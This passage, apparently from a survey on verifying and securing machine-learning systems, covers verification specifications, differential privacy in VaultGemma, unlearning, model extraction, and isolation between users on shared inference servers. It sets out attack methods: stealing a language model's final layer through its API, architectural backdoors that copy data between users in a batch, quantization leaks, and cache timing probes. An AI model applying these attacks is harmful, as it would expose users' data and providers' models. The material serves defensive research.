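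The bank's income rule therefore fits in one query. Suppose the model has two inputs, income and debt, and approves when its score is positive. After a line that gives the version, the query is

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (> U[0] X[0]))
(assert (== U[1] X[1]))
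(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= V[0] 0.0))
```

The query describes a violation in which the second applicant earns more than the first and has the same debt, yet the model approves only the first. If the solver finds no such pair, the rule holds. The "equal-to" line declares that both networks are the same file, so the solver can reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

The word "real" addresses the rounding problem from the last section by explicitly permitting the solver to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. An author who wants a proof about 32-bit arithmetic writes "float32" instead. A solver that ignores rounding does not comply with the standard if it answers such a query.

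Adoption is harder to judge. Roy and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the developers of several leading solvers had committed to version 2.0, and that VNN-COMP 2026 would include benchmarks in the new format. Solvers can comply without supporting every feature, but they must report what they support. VNN-LIB has a searchable database of these reports, so a user can look for a solver that accepts two networks before writing the query above.

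CAISAR remains useful for solvers that accept only one network, and for specifications that loop over a data file or define their own functions. Neither CAISAR nor VNN-LIB 2.0 can generally handle a "for every" followed by a "there is". For example, the bank might want to guarantee that for every refused applicant, there is a feasible change to their finances that would get them approved. The feasible changes form a continuous range, so no finite query can list them all. The no-trigger property for backdoors has the same order of quantifiers, but VNN-LIB 2.0 can express it for a finite test set by using one copy of the network per image.

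### When the property is about what an image shows

A car should brake when it sees a stop sign. To state this over raw pixels, an engineer would have to describe every possible stop sign at every angle and in every light. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network g, called a specification network, to detect the sign. If f is the network that drives the car, the property becomes

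for every x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

This is a condition on two networks given the same input. Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to check it, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can now express it directly.

Xie and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which f must recognise a digit or traffic sign whenever g does. The networks had three hidden layers of at most 12 neurons each, and the traffic signs were only 16 × 16 pixels. For traffic signs, the verifier proved the property for every pair of networks. For digits, it found a counterexample for every pair except one, on which it timed out. They suspect that the low resolution of the signs explains the difference. A property of this form also holds if g never outputs "yes", so a user should check that g sometimes does.

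The proof is only as reliable as g. If a sticker on a stop sign fools g, the property doesn't require the car to brake, so it holds even if the sticker also fools f. Two networks trained on similar data may well share such weaknesses. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend using different data and a different architecture for g, and suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply specification networks. The car maker would then rely on the supplier's training data and the integrity of the delivered file, so every earlier attack in the lifecycle applies to g too.

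One proposal uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to limit a property to realistic images. A large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike the training data. The restriction removes many meaningless counterexamples, but it is risky for a security property because attackers can submit unrealistic images.

### Patterns inside the network

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) avoids the second network by writing the property in terms of the first network's neurons. An activation pattern lists some ReLU neurons that must be on and others that must be off. To find a pattern for the digit 1, the program runs all training images of 1 through the network. It lists a neuron as on if the neuron is on for at least a share δ of the images, and as off if the neuron is on for at most a share 1 − δ. A verifier then tries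 to prove that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1.

A high δ gives a short list that most images satisfy, including some images of the wrong digit. The table sums Geng and colleagues' counts for the ten digits on 10,000 test images.

| δ | Images that fit their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
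| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues say that a pattern they could verify covers up to 84% of the test images. That figure probably refers to a single digit, since 959 of the 1,135 images of a 1 fit the pattern at δ = 0.99. They say that certified balls around the training images cover none of the test images, because new images of the same digit are usually further from a training image than its nearest adversarial example is. A pattern can also be combined with a ball around an image. Fixing some neurons as on or off leaves the verifier fewer cases to check, which allowed a radius up to ten times as large on CIFAR-10.

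This method requires trusting the network under test, because the patterns will reflect anything the network has learned wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that fits the verified pattern for 1, so the proof guarantees that the network answers "1". (They include it as an example of imperfect data, and the label may be the mistake.) In a backdoored network, an image with the trigger might likewise fit the target class's pattern, and a valid proof would then guarantee the answer the attacker wanted. Patterns are also specific to one set of parameters, so the developer has to extract and verify them again after retraining.

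### A logic for whole datasets

None of these languages can directly express the requirement that a classifier be right at least 90% of the time. Yusuke Kawamoto proposed a logic for such statements in *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) and *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020). It is based on epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, in which an observer knows a statement if it is true in every "possible world" that the observer can't distinguish from the real one. In the 2020 version, each possible world is a dataset.

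In simplified notation, a robustness requirement could read

K_ε (accuracy ≥ 90%),

where K_ε means "in every dataset that results from changing each input by at most ε". Fairness can be expressed as a limit on knowledge: an observer who sees the decisions for two groups must be unable to tell the groups apart. Writing both properties in one logic lets Kawamoto prove relationships between them and ordinary measures of accuracy.

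He provides no program that checks the formulas against a trained network. Existing verifiers can prove the robustness formula above for a finite test set by showing that certified accuracy is at least 90%. A developer would need a different method for an unknown population, or for the fairness formulas in general.

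## Leaks of training data and copying of the model

An attacker can also try to learn something a deployed model's owner wanted to keep secret, without changing the model's answers. If the bank trained its loan model on past borrowers, an attacker may want to know whether a certain person was among them, and a competitor may want to copy the model. Leaks of training data are a larger risk with language models, which can repeat passages of their training text word for word. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, which puts a mathematically guaranteed limit on such leaks. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight model trained this way from the start.

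### Five games about training data

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, collected published definitions of attacks on training data and rewrote them as security games. For membership inference at the bank, the game goes like this:

1. A referee draws 999 loan records at random from the population, and then two more, z₀ and z₁.
2. The referee tosses a fair coin, adds z₀ to the 999 for heads or z₁ for tails, and trains a model on the result.
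3. The attacker sees the model and z₀, and guesses whether z₀ was in the training set.

They measure the attacker's advantage as 2 · Pr(win) − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who always wins. The other four games have different goals:

| Game | What the attacker must find out |
|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | A missing part of a record, such as a borrower's income |
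| Data reconstruction | A complete training record |
| Property inference | A fact about the population behind the data, such as the share of self-employed borrowers |
| Differential privacy distinguishability | Which of two datasets, differing in one record, produced the model |

The last game is a worst-case version of membership inference, because the attacker chooses both candidate records and all the others. The membership game above measures only an average, which can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack recognises 2% of the borrowers in the training set with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. It wins only 50.5% of the time, even though those 2% have completely lost their privacy. People with unusual records often face the highest risk.

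Small changes to a game can also make its result meaningless. For example, some researchers draw the non-members only from records outside the training set. Suppose half the population has the same record x₀. The training set almost certainly contains x₀, and the referee then never presents it as a non-member. An attacker who says "member" exactly when shown x₀ has an advantage of about ½ without looking at the model.

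For every pair of games, Salem and colleagues proved that security in one does or does not imply security in the other. For example, resistance to membership inference does not in general imply resistance to reconstruction, partly because their reconstruction game gives the attacker every training record except the target.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one record and every set S of possible models,

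Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The probability is over the random choices in training. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The δ allows for rare failures. In *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) point out that a procedure could publish the whole dataset with probability δ and still satisfy the definition. VaultGemma's δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion.

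The attacker's limit follows directly. Let D contain the target's record and D′ lack it, and let S be the set of models for which the attacker says "member". The true-positive rate (TPR) is then Pr(M(D) ∈ S) and the false-positive rate (FPR) is Pr(M(D′) ∈ S), so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2, and e² is about 7.4. An attacker who mislabels 1% of non-members as members can therefore correctly identify at most about 7.4% of members. This limit holds for any attack, even if the attacker can read all the parameters and has unlimited computing power.

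The limit is weaker for attackers who tolerate more mistakes. Applying the definition to the "non-member" answers gives a second bound. Under both bounds, an attacker could still win the coin-toss game up to 88% of the time at ε = 2. Real attacks may succeed much less often, but the guarantee alone doesn't ensure that.

The differential privacy bound is most useful against reconstruction when the secret is hard to guess. Suppose one training sequence contains a random four-digit PIN that appears nowhere else. An attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN from a model trained without that sequence, and at most a 7.4 in 10,000 chance from a model trained with it. But differential privacy doesn't stop property inference, because the share of self-employed borrowers hardly depends on any single record.

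### Clipping and noise in VaultGemma's training

VaultGemma's developers used DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy. It changes ordinary gradient descent as follows:

1. Include each training example in the batch with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute each example's gradient g and, if it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the shrunken gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and use the result to update the parameters.

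With C = 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping limits how much one example can change the sum, and the noise hides a change of that size. Abstract Gradient Training also clips gradients, but clips each entry separately.

The privacy loss then has to be added up over the whole run. One convenient measure is the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If an example takes part in every step, each step contributes at most α/(2σ²). After T steps, the formulas in Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, give

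ε = Tα/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

for any α above 1. With σ = 10, 100 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best choice is α ≈ 5.8, which gives ε ≈ 5.3.

VaultGemma's training used a much smaller σ, 0.614, and 100,000 steps. Each step used a random batch of about 518,000 sequences from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence was absent from nearly every step, and an attacker doesn't know which steps used it. Sinha and colleagues computed ε ≤ 2 with a numerical method that accounts for this random sampling. If every sequence had been used in every step, ε would be above 130,000, which is too large to give any protection.

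Large batches also protect the model's quality, because the program adds the noise once per batch and then divides it by the batch size. The noise in VaultGemma's average gradient was only about 0.0000012C per coordinate. Large batches need more computing power, and the developers trained on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, the noise also makes training less stable.

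The finished model has one billion parameters. The scores in the table are percentages, and the benchmark names come from Google's *vaultgemma 1b* model card. Gemma 3 and GPT-2 were trained without differential privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| ARC-e | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
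| ARC-c | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Even that is slightly generous, since GPT-2 did better on three of these six tests. ARC-c mostly has four-option questions, so VaultGemma's score of 26.5% is barely better than guessing. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 doesn't show exactly how much private training lowers performance, because VaultGemma uses the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2.

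### Text that appears more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training program packed documents into these sequences, so a long document may span several. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence.

The protection weakens quickly when a text is repeated. If the text appears in k sequences, the definition must be applied k times, so ε becomes kε. With ε = 2, five copies raise the bound from e^ε, about 7.4, to e^(5ε), about 22,000. A completion that a model trained without the text would produce once in 22,000 attempts could then appear every time. Luck and colleagues' attack on audits of private training exploited this weakness by entering one person's record ten times.

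Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed for 10% errors, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

Most of those samples were probably rare texts. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

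These results don't contradict the guarantee, which gives little protection to text with many copies. They also don't show how often each passage appeared in VaultGemma's own training data, which Google has not published. Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 prompts asking for contact details, and two of the answers matched real people. They acknowledge that the matches aren't evidence of memorisation, since they can't check whether those details were in the training data.

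The bank should choose the unit of protection before training. If one borrower has eight loans on file, a guarantee for single records protects that borrower much less than the stated ε suggests. The bank can instead treat all of a person's records as one unit, clip their combined gradient, and accept more noise.

### From the proof to the program

The privacy guarantee is proved for an algorithm, and the program that trains the model can differ from that algorithm. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) showed how large the difference can be by auditing Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its published code trained a digit classifier to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed guarantee of (0.21, 10⁻⁵).

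The researchers trained 100,000 models on the MNIST digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image. Their attack said "member" whenever a model's loss on that image was below 2.64. It was right for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrong for 174 of those trained without it. At that false-positive rate, the claimed guarantee would have allowed a true-positive rate of about 0.22%, and the attack achieved 4.9%. Allowing for chance, the researchers concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below 10⁻¹⁰. (Training only 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claimed value with 99% confidence.)

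The cause was a mistake in scaling the noise. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, so each image's contribution was already divided by 4,096 before clipping. The program then divided the assumed effect of one image by 4,096 again, so it added far too little noise. The developers confirmed the error, and correcting it made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

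Like any test with known attacks, an audit can refute a guarantee but can't establish one. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) presents attacks that come close to the theoretical limit on standard datasets, which makes an audit that finds no violation more informative. But an audit that requires training a thousand models is infeasible for a model the size of VaultGemma.

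A proof can also describe a different algorithm from the one a program runs. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual analysis stops at the noisy sum and ignores the later division by the batch size. Dividing by a fixed public number is harmless, because a calculation on a private result cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. But some programs divide by a number that depends on the size of the dataset. Adding one record to a dataset of 1,000 then shrinks the noise by about 0.1%, which an attacker could not detect in one coordinate but could measure across ten million.

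Wang and colleagues audited the code of four published methods and measured more leakage than the usual analysis allows. Three of the four use Opacus, Meta's library for private training. The paper is a preprint and its audits used small datasets, so how much this matters in practice is still unclear. The effect should shrink as datasets grow, although the researchers say one recent version of Opacus can be affected even with large datasets. The objection doesn't apply directly to VaultGemma, whose analysis compares a sequence with a blank one and so keeps the number of sequences the same.

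Machine-checked proofs can remove some of these errors. De Medeiros and colleagues built SampCert, a library in the proof assistant Lean with more than 12,000 lines of proof. It contains programs that draw random noise and proofs that the noise has exactly the intended distribution. Ordinary programs round their noise, so adding it to 3 may give a result that adding it to 4 never could. A single output can then reveal which number was the true one. SampCert avoids this by drawing whole numbers and calculating with exact fractions.

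Amazon Web Services uses these samplers in its differential privacy products. Users still have to trust the operating system's random bytes and the translation from Lean into executable code, which in one version involves 57 lines of C++. SampCert doesn't cover floating-point noise or information that leaks through a program's running time. It also wouldn't have caught the error in Backpropagation Clipping, where a correct sampler would still have produced noise of the wrong size.

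Sato's October 2026 draft covers a different part of the system. It proves a privacy bound for DP-SGD with random batches in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. The bound is rough, and the proof concerns exact real numbers rather than code used in practice. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes using a protected area of the processor to monitor DP-SGD as it runs on untrusted graphics cards and to produce evidence that the program followed the required steps.

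| Work | Part of the training system it covers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues' audit | The whole training program, judged by its outputs | That a guarantee holds |
| SampCert | The code that draws the noise | That the program clips correctly or requests enough noise |
| Sato's proof | The DP-SGD algorithm | That any program implements it |
| *Towards TEE-Certified DP* | The steps of one training run | That the steps guarantee the claimed ε |

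No single row covers everything from the definition to the finished parameters. VaultGemma's guarantee also depends on Google's libraries for clipping, noise and privacy accounting being correct.

### Deleting a record after training

Suppose a borrower asks the bank to delete her record z after the model is already in use. Removing it from the archive doesn't remove its influence on θ. Machine unlearning means changing the trained model as if the record had never been there. Let U be the procedure that does this. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

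Pr(U(M(D), D, z) ∈ S) = Pr(M(D \ {z}) ∈ S).

In words, the result must have the same distribution as a model trained from scratch without z. Retraining satisfies this but takes a lot of computation. A bank that uses the voting method from the section on web data can retrain with less, because each record affects only one of the models. With 50 models of equal size, it would repeat about a fiftieth of the training.

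Approximate unlearning allows the two probabilities to differ in either direction by up to a factor of e^ε plus a small δ, as in differential privacy. A model trained with (ε, δ)-differential privacy already satisfies this for one record, even if U does nothing. But with ε = 2, ten deletions raise the factor to e²⁰, about 485 million, so the bank would have to retrain long before the tenth.

A weaker condition, that the parameters after unlearning are close to those a retrained model would have, is a poor guide to whether the two models behave alike. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 in each of ten layers, so that an input of 1 gives 1,024. If every weight is 2.1 instead, the output is 1,668. Even a tiny change in the weights can reverse the decision on an applicant whose score is almost zero. Conversely, two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons can have very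 different lists of parameters and give identical answers.

Parameters close to those of a retrained model can also contain the deleted record. A malicious program could store the borrower's income in the eighth decimal place of a few weights. The parameters would be within a millionth of the retrained model's, and the two models would give the same answer to almost every application, but anyone who read the parameters could recover the income.

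Adding noise to the parameters can hide the differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one. If their parameters are at most 0.01 apart in Euclidean distance, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives ε ≈ 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, by the same formula as for DP-SGD. The bank needs a proven bound on the distance, which parameter intervals like those of Abstract Gradient Training can supply for small models. It also has to check that the model still works with that much noise in every weight.

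Even exact unlearning can leak information to someone who saw both versions of the model. Salem and colleagues describe a game called deletion inference, in which the attacker compares the models from before and after a deletion and guesses which of two records was deleted. The borrower's request may reveal that she was in the data. And once a developer has published a model's parameters, as Google did with VaultGemma, unlearning can't change the copies that others have downloaded.

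### Copying a model through its interface

Many companies keep their models' parameters secret and sell access to the models' answers. A customer can use those answers for model extraction, also called model stealing. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than 100 papers on these attacks and the defences against them. Some attacks recover the architecture, the training settings or the parameters. Most use the target model to label data, then train a substitute model on that data.

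For simple models, the copy can be exact. If the bank's loan score is a weighted sum of 20 features plus a constant, the model has 21 unknown numbers. An attacker who gets the scores of 21 suitably different applications can find these numbers by solving 21 linear equations.

Large language models are far too complex for this, but their last step is also linear. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. At each step, a language model computes a list h of internal values and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. VaultGemma, for example, has 1,152 internal values and 256,128 tokens. If Google had kept its parameters secret but revealed all the scores, an attacker could have proceeded as follows:

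1. Send many different prompts and record the list of scores for each.
2. Find out how many of these lists are independent. After 1,152, every new list is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals the number of internal values.
3. Use the independent lists to reconstruct W.

The attack recovers W only up to multiplication on the right by an invertible matrix A, because (WA)(A⁻¹h) equals Wh, so W and WA can produce the same scores. It reveals nothing about the layers before the last one.

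Commercial interfaces didn't reveal all the scores, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of any token. An attacker could work out the remaining scores by raising different tokens' scores in turn. The researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They had informed OpenAI and Google beforehand, and both companies then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack needed both features together, so a provider can obstruct it by restricting either one or their combined use.

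That blocked only one way of extracting one layer. A general guarantee against copying would first need an agreed formal property, and none yet plays the role that differential privacy plays for training data. One candidate, stated as a security game, is that no attacker making at most q queries can build a copy that agrees with the model on more than a stated share of inputs. But researchers disagree about what counts as a copy. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish a substitute that is accurate on the original task from one that reproduces the target's answers, including its mistakes. The attacker's own data also matters, since someone with good data could train a similar model without any queries.

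Differential privacy hides any single record but leaves the general patterns usable, and a model's general patterns are what both a copier and a paying customer want. An honest customer who scores 21 varied applicants with the linear loan model receives enough information to copy it. Any guarantee against copying would therefore have to restrict honest use of that model too, or assume that some models are hard to learn from their outputs.

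Many providers watch for queries that suggest someone is copying their model. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer proved that no efficient monitor can both let ordinary customers use the model freely and provably stop anyone who is copying it. His proof applies to models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, and it assumes that learning parity with noise is hard enough. This is the problem of finding a hidden rule from examples with some wrong answers, and cryptographers widely believe it to be hard. The attacker can choose queries that no efficient monitor can tell apart from ordinary ones, and use the answers to reconstruct the model.

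The theorem covers monitors that judge customers by their queries. A provider can also change the answers, such as by returning only "approve" or "refuse" or by adding noise to the scores. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attackers can get around many of the published defences and that others work only under specific conditions. Less detailed answers still tend to increase the number of queries an attacker needs, which can make copying expensive if the provider charges for each query. Whether copying costs more than training a similar model independently depends on the price per query and the best attack known at the time.

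## Keeping users apart on a shared inference server

A server that runs a language model for many customers usually processes their requests together, because the GPU has to read all the parameters from memory for every pass through the model and can often handle several requests in the same pass with little extra time. The server collects requests from different users into a batch, runs the model once, and sends each user their own part of the result. If the bank uses such a service to summarise loan applications, its text goes through the same computation as text from other customers.

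The bank expects those strangers to have no influence on its summaries and to learn nothing about its applicants. Let X = (x₁, …, x_b) be a batch of b requests and F(X, θ)ᵢ the output for user i. Batch isolation requires that

for every user i and all batches X and X′ with xᵢ = xᵢ′: F(X, θ)ᵢ = F(X′, θ)ᵢ.

If the model samples its output at random, both runs must use the same random numbers for user i. Two runs are enough to refute the property, so it is a 2-safety property, and it is also a case of noninterference. The property covers both data theft and manipulation. It fails with the attacker as user i if the attacker's output depends on the bank's request, and with the bank as user i if the attacker can change the bank's summary.

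### Backdoors in the model graph

A model file contains the learned parameters and the graph of operations that use them. The backdoors in delivered models described earlier are mostly in the parameters and change the answer to the attacker's own input. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor in the graph instead. The added operations do nothing until a request contains a secret trigger, and then they move data from one user's part of the batch to another's.

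The attacker has to alter the model before the provider loads it, but afterwards needs only an ordinary user account. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from third parties who convert popular models to other file formats or publish fine-tuned versions on sites such as Hugging Face.

Once triggered, the backdoor can give the attacker a copy of the victim's output or replace that output with the attacker's. Both attacks always work because the graph copies the data. A third version shifts the model's internal values while it answers the victim. In tests on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this version could make a model refuse a request or repeat the victim's question, although the success rate varied a lot with the layer altered. Attackers can't choose who shares their batch, so targeting a particular person is difficult, while eavesdropping on whoever is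 there is easier.

### Labels that follow the data

To detect such backdoors, the researchers built a checker that tracks which users' data can reach which outputs:

1. Give every number in user i's input the label i. Constants such as the learned weights get no label.
2. Go through the graph one operation at a time, and give each result the labels of all the inputs that might have influenced it.
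3. At the end, check that user i's output carries no label except i.

With hundreds of users, a single number could collect hundreds of labels, so the checker stores only the smallest and largest. A number that depends only on user 2 has the pair (2, 2). If an operation combines it with a number from user 7, the result has the pair (2, 7). Later operations can lower the minimum or raise the maximum but can't make them equal again, so the evidence of mixing remains. The pair doesn't show whether user 5 was also involved, but the checker only needs to detect that data from different users was mixed.

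The checker gives the bank's label to any operation that might copy the bank's data to another user, whether or not the copying happens in a particular run, so the trigger doesn't matter either. Unlike the searches for triggers in learned parameters, the checker doesn't have to consider possible pixel values.

The method is sound under its assumptions but incomplete. If a graph adds another user's number to the bank's and then subtracts it, the exact result doesn't change, but the checker still reports a leak. Interval arithmetic raises false alarms for the same reason.

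Batch isolation is much easier to prove than robustness because it depends on the structure of the computation graph rather than the values of the weights. When a layer multiplies a batch by a weight matrix, each row of the result comes from one row of the batch, whatever numbers the matrix contains. A robustness verifier needs those numbers and may have to search through many cases, while the label checker needs only one pass through the graph. A developer who retrains the model can normally keep the certificate if the graph, the input sizes and any constants that control how data moves stay the same.

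Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the ONNX Community on Hugging Face. Even the most complex took less than 30 minutes on a machine without a GPU. The checker proved 361 files free of leaks between users, found leaks in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The analysis requires a model that uses batching, has fixed tensor sizes and contains only operations for which the checker has a rule, so a model in this last group may still be safe.

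Each proof also holds only for one set of input sizes. A malicious graph could pass the check at one size and leak data between users at another, so a provider would have to check every version it deploys.

### A leak through rounding to 8 bits

All 269 leaks came from a standard operation, DynamicQuantizeLinear, and none from a planted backdoor. The operation converts a model's intermediate values to 8-bit integers to save memory and time, using a scale computed from the values of the entire batch.

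In a simple version of this conversion, the integers run from −127 to 127 and the scale is m/127, where m is the largest absolute value in the batch. The program divides each value by the scale and rounds it, and later multiplies it by the scale again. Suppose one of the bank's values is 0.30:

| Largest value in the batch | Scale | Stored integer | Value the model then uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00787 | 38 | 0.299 |
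| 100 | 0.787 | 0 | 0 |

If a stranger's request produces the value 100, the bank's 0.30 is rounded to 0, even though the bank sent the same text. Other versions divide the range from the smallest value to the largest into 255 equal steps. If that range were 0 to 100, the bank's 0.30 would become about 0.39.

The influence runs in both directions, so an attacker can learn about other requests from changes in their own output. Küchler and colleagues thought this might be difficult to exploit. A year later, *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can work under laboratory conditions. The attacker knew which model the server was running and could test possible inputs against it. With one attacker and one victim in each batch, the attacker recovered between 99.6% and 100% of the victim's tokens from a language model. Larger batches and varying hardware would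 make this harder on a real service.

The fix is to compute a separate scale for each token, so that no user's values affect another's. Many servers do this because it preserves accuracy better, and on modern GPUs it can be faster. However, Foerster and colleagues found that one 8-bit mode of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, computed a single scale for the whole batch by default. The corresponding functions in ONNX Runtime and PyTorch did the same, and SGLang, another server program, offered a single scale as an option.

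In some models, the architecture itself lets users in the same batch affect each other. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its sub-networks, and in some versions each sub-network accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's. Earlier work cited by Küchler and colleagues used such effects to steal prompts. The developer would have to change the routing to restore isolation.

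### The same graph on a real GPU

The label checker treats a matrix multiplication as one exact operation, but a GPU computes it as a long series of rounded additions, and their order may depend on the batch size. The bank's output can then change slightly with the number of other requests, even if the graph passed the check.

These changes can be large enough to alter a model's prediction. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and ran them under varied conditions. Changing only the shape of the batch never changed a label in 32-bit arithmetic, but in a common 16-bit format it moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between classes. Labels changed mostly where the leading classes were nearly tied. An attacker would probably learn little from this beyond the size of the batch, which Küchler and colleagues don't treat as secret,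 but the equation still fails for batches of different sizes.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) states a stricter property for a whole server. If a request has the same prompt and starting random state in any two runs with the same model and deployment settings, the model's scores and chosen tokens must agree, bit for bit, at every position that both runs reach. This must also hold when the server splits a long prompt into pieces or reuses stored results.

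The table compares scores for the same prompts run alone and in various batches, giving the number of identical results out of 296. The special modes are those that vLLM and SGLang offer for reproducible output, used here with the FlashAttention 3 library.

| Server | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 81 |
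| SGLang, deterministic mode | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

Vosti is an inference server built together with its proof. One part of the proof shows that each request's scores depend only on its own tokens, however the server schedules requests and manages its memory. The other part shows that the GPU programs apply the same operations in the same order to a given request, whatever else is in the batch. The server has about 14,000 lines of code, and the proof has about 65,000.

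The proof relies on the compiler and the GPU behaving as assumed, and on its two parts being connected correctly. Vosti runs on one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models. In a test that was mostly text generation, it was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than the default modes of both servers.

### Response times and shared caches

A user can also observe how long an answer takes. If tᵢ is the response time for user i, full isolation would require the pair (F(X, θ)ᵢ, tᵢ) to stay the same when other users' requests change. Neither the label checker nor Vosti covers response times.

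Shared caches create an easily measured difference in response time. While processing a prompt, a language model computes intermediate values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The server can store these values and reuse them for later prompts that begin the same way. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the usual lookup depends only on the tokens, so it also finds values stored for a different customer. The output is still correct, but the first token arrives sooner than it would without the stored values.

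An attacker can therefore send a guess and time the response. If the bank's prompts begin with the applicant's name and address, a fast response to the same opening suggests the bank recently processed that person's application. The guess has to match from the first token, and the server stores values in blocks, so a very short match may reveal nothing. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the signal also depends on the model's size, the hardware and how busy the server is.

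*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested for this on commercial services by comparing response times for prompts that should and shouldn't have been in the cache. The test detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of these providers shared the cache among all customers. In most cases of detected caching, one earlier request from the "victim" was enough. The test can miss a cache, as it did at DeepSeek, where the service's own responses confirmed that caching had taken place. Providers may have changed their systems since.

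Giving each customer a separate cache stops these leaks, but the server then has to recompute prompt openings that many customers share. *Mirage* (2026) keeps the shared cache and disguises response times once it detects a pattern of requests that looks like probing, so its protection depends on recognising the attack.

### Keystone and its specification

Qin and colleagues point out that a server could satisfy Vosti's property by returning zeros to everyone. The Keystone project aims to prove that the answers are also correct. Donaldson (2026), one of its leaders, describes it as a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland to build language-model serving software that has machine-checked proofs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds it through its Safeguarded AI programme.

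The project's specification is unusually simple for such a large system. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes the next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. The team wants to prove that a fast server refines this function, meaning that the server returns only what the function allows. The proof would have to cover batching, cached prompts and how the server divides its memory. Since other users' requests aren't among the function's inputs, the proof would also show that one user's requests can't affect another user's outputs.

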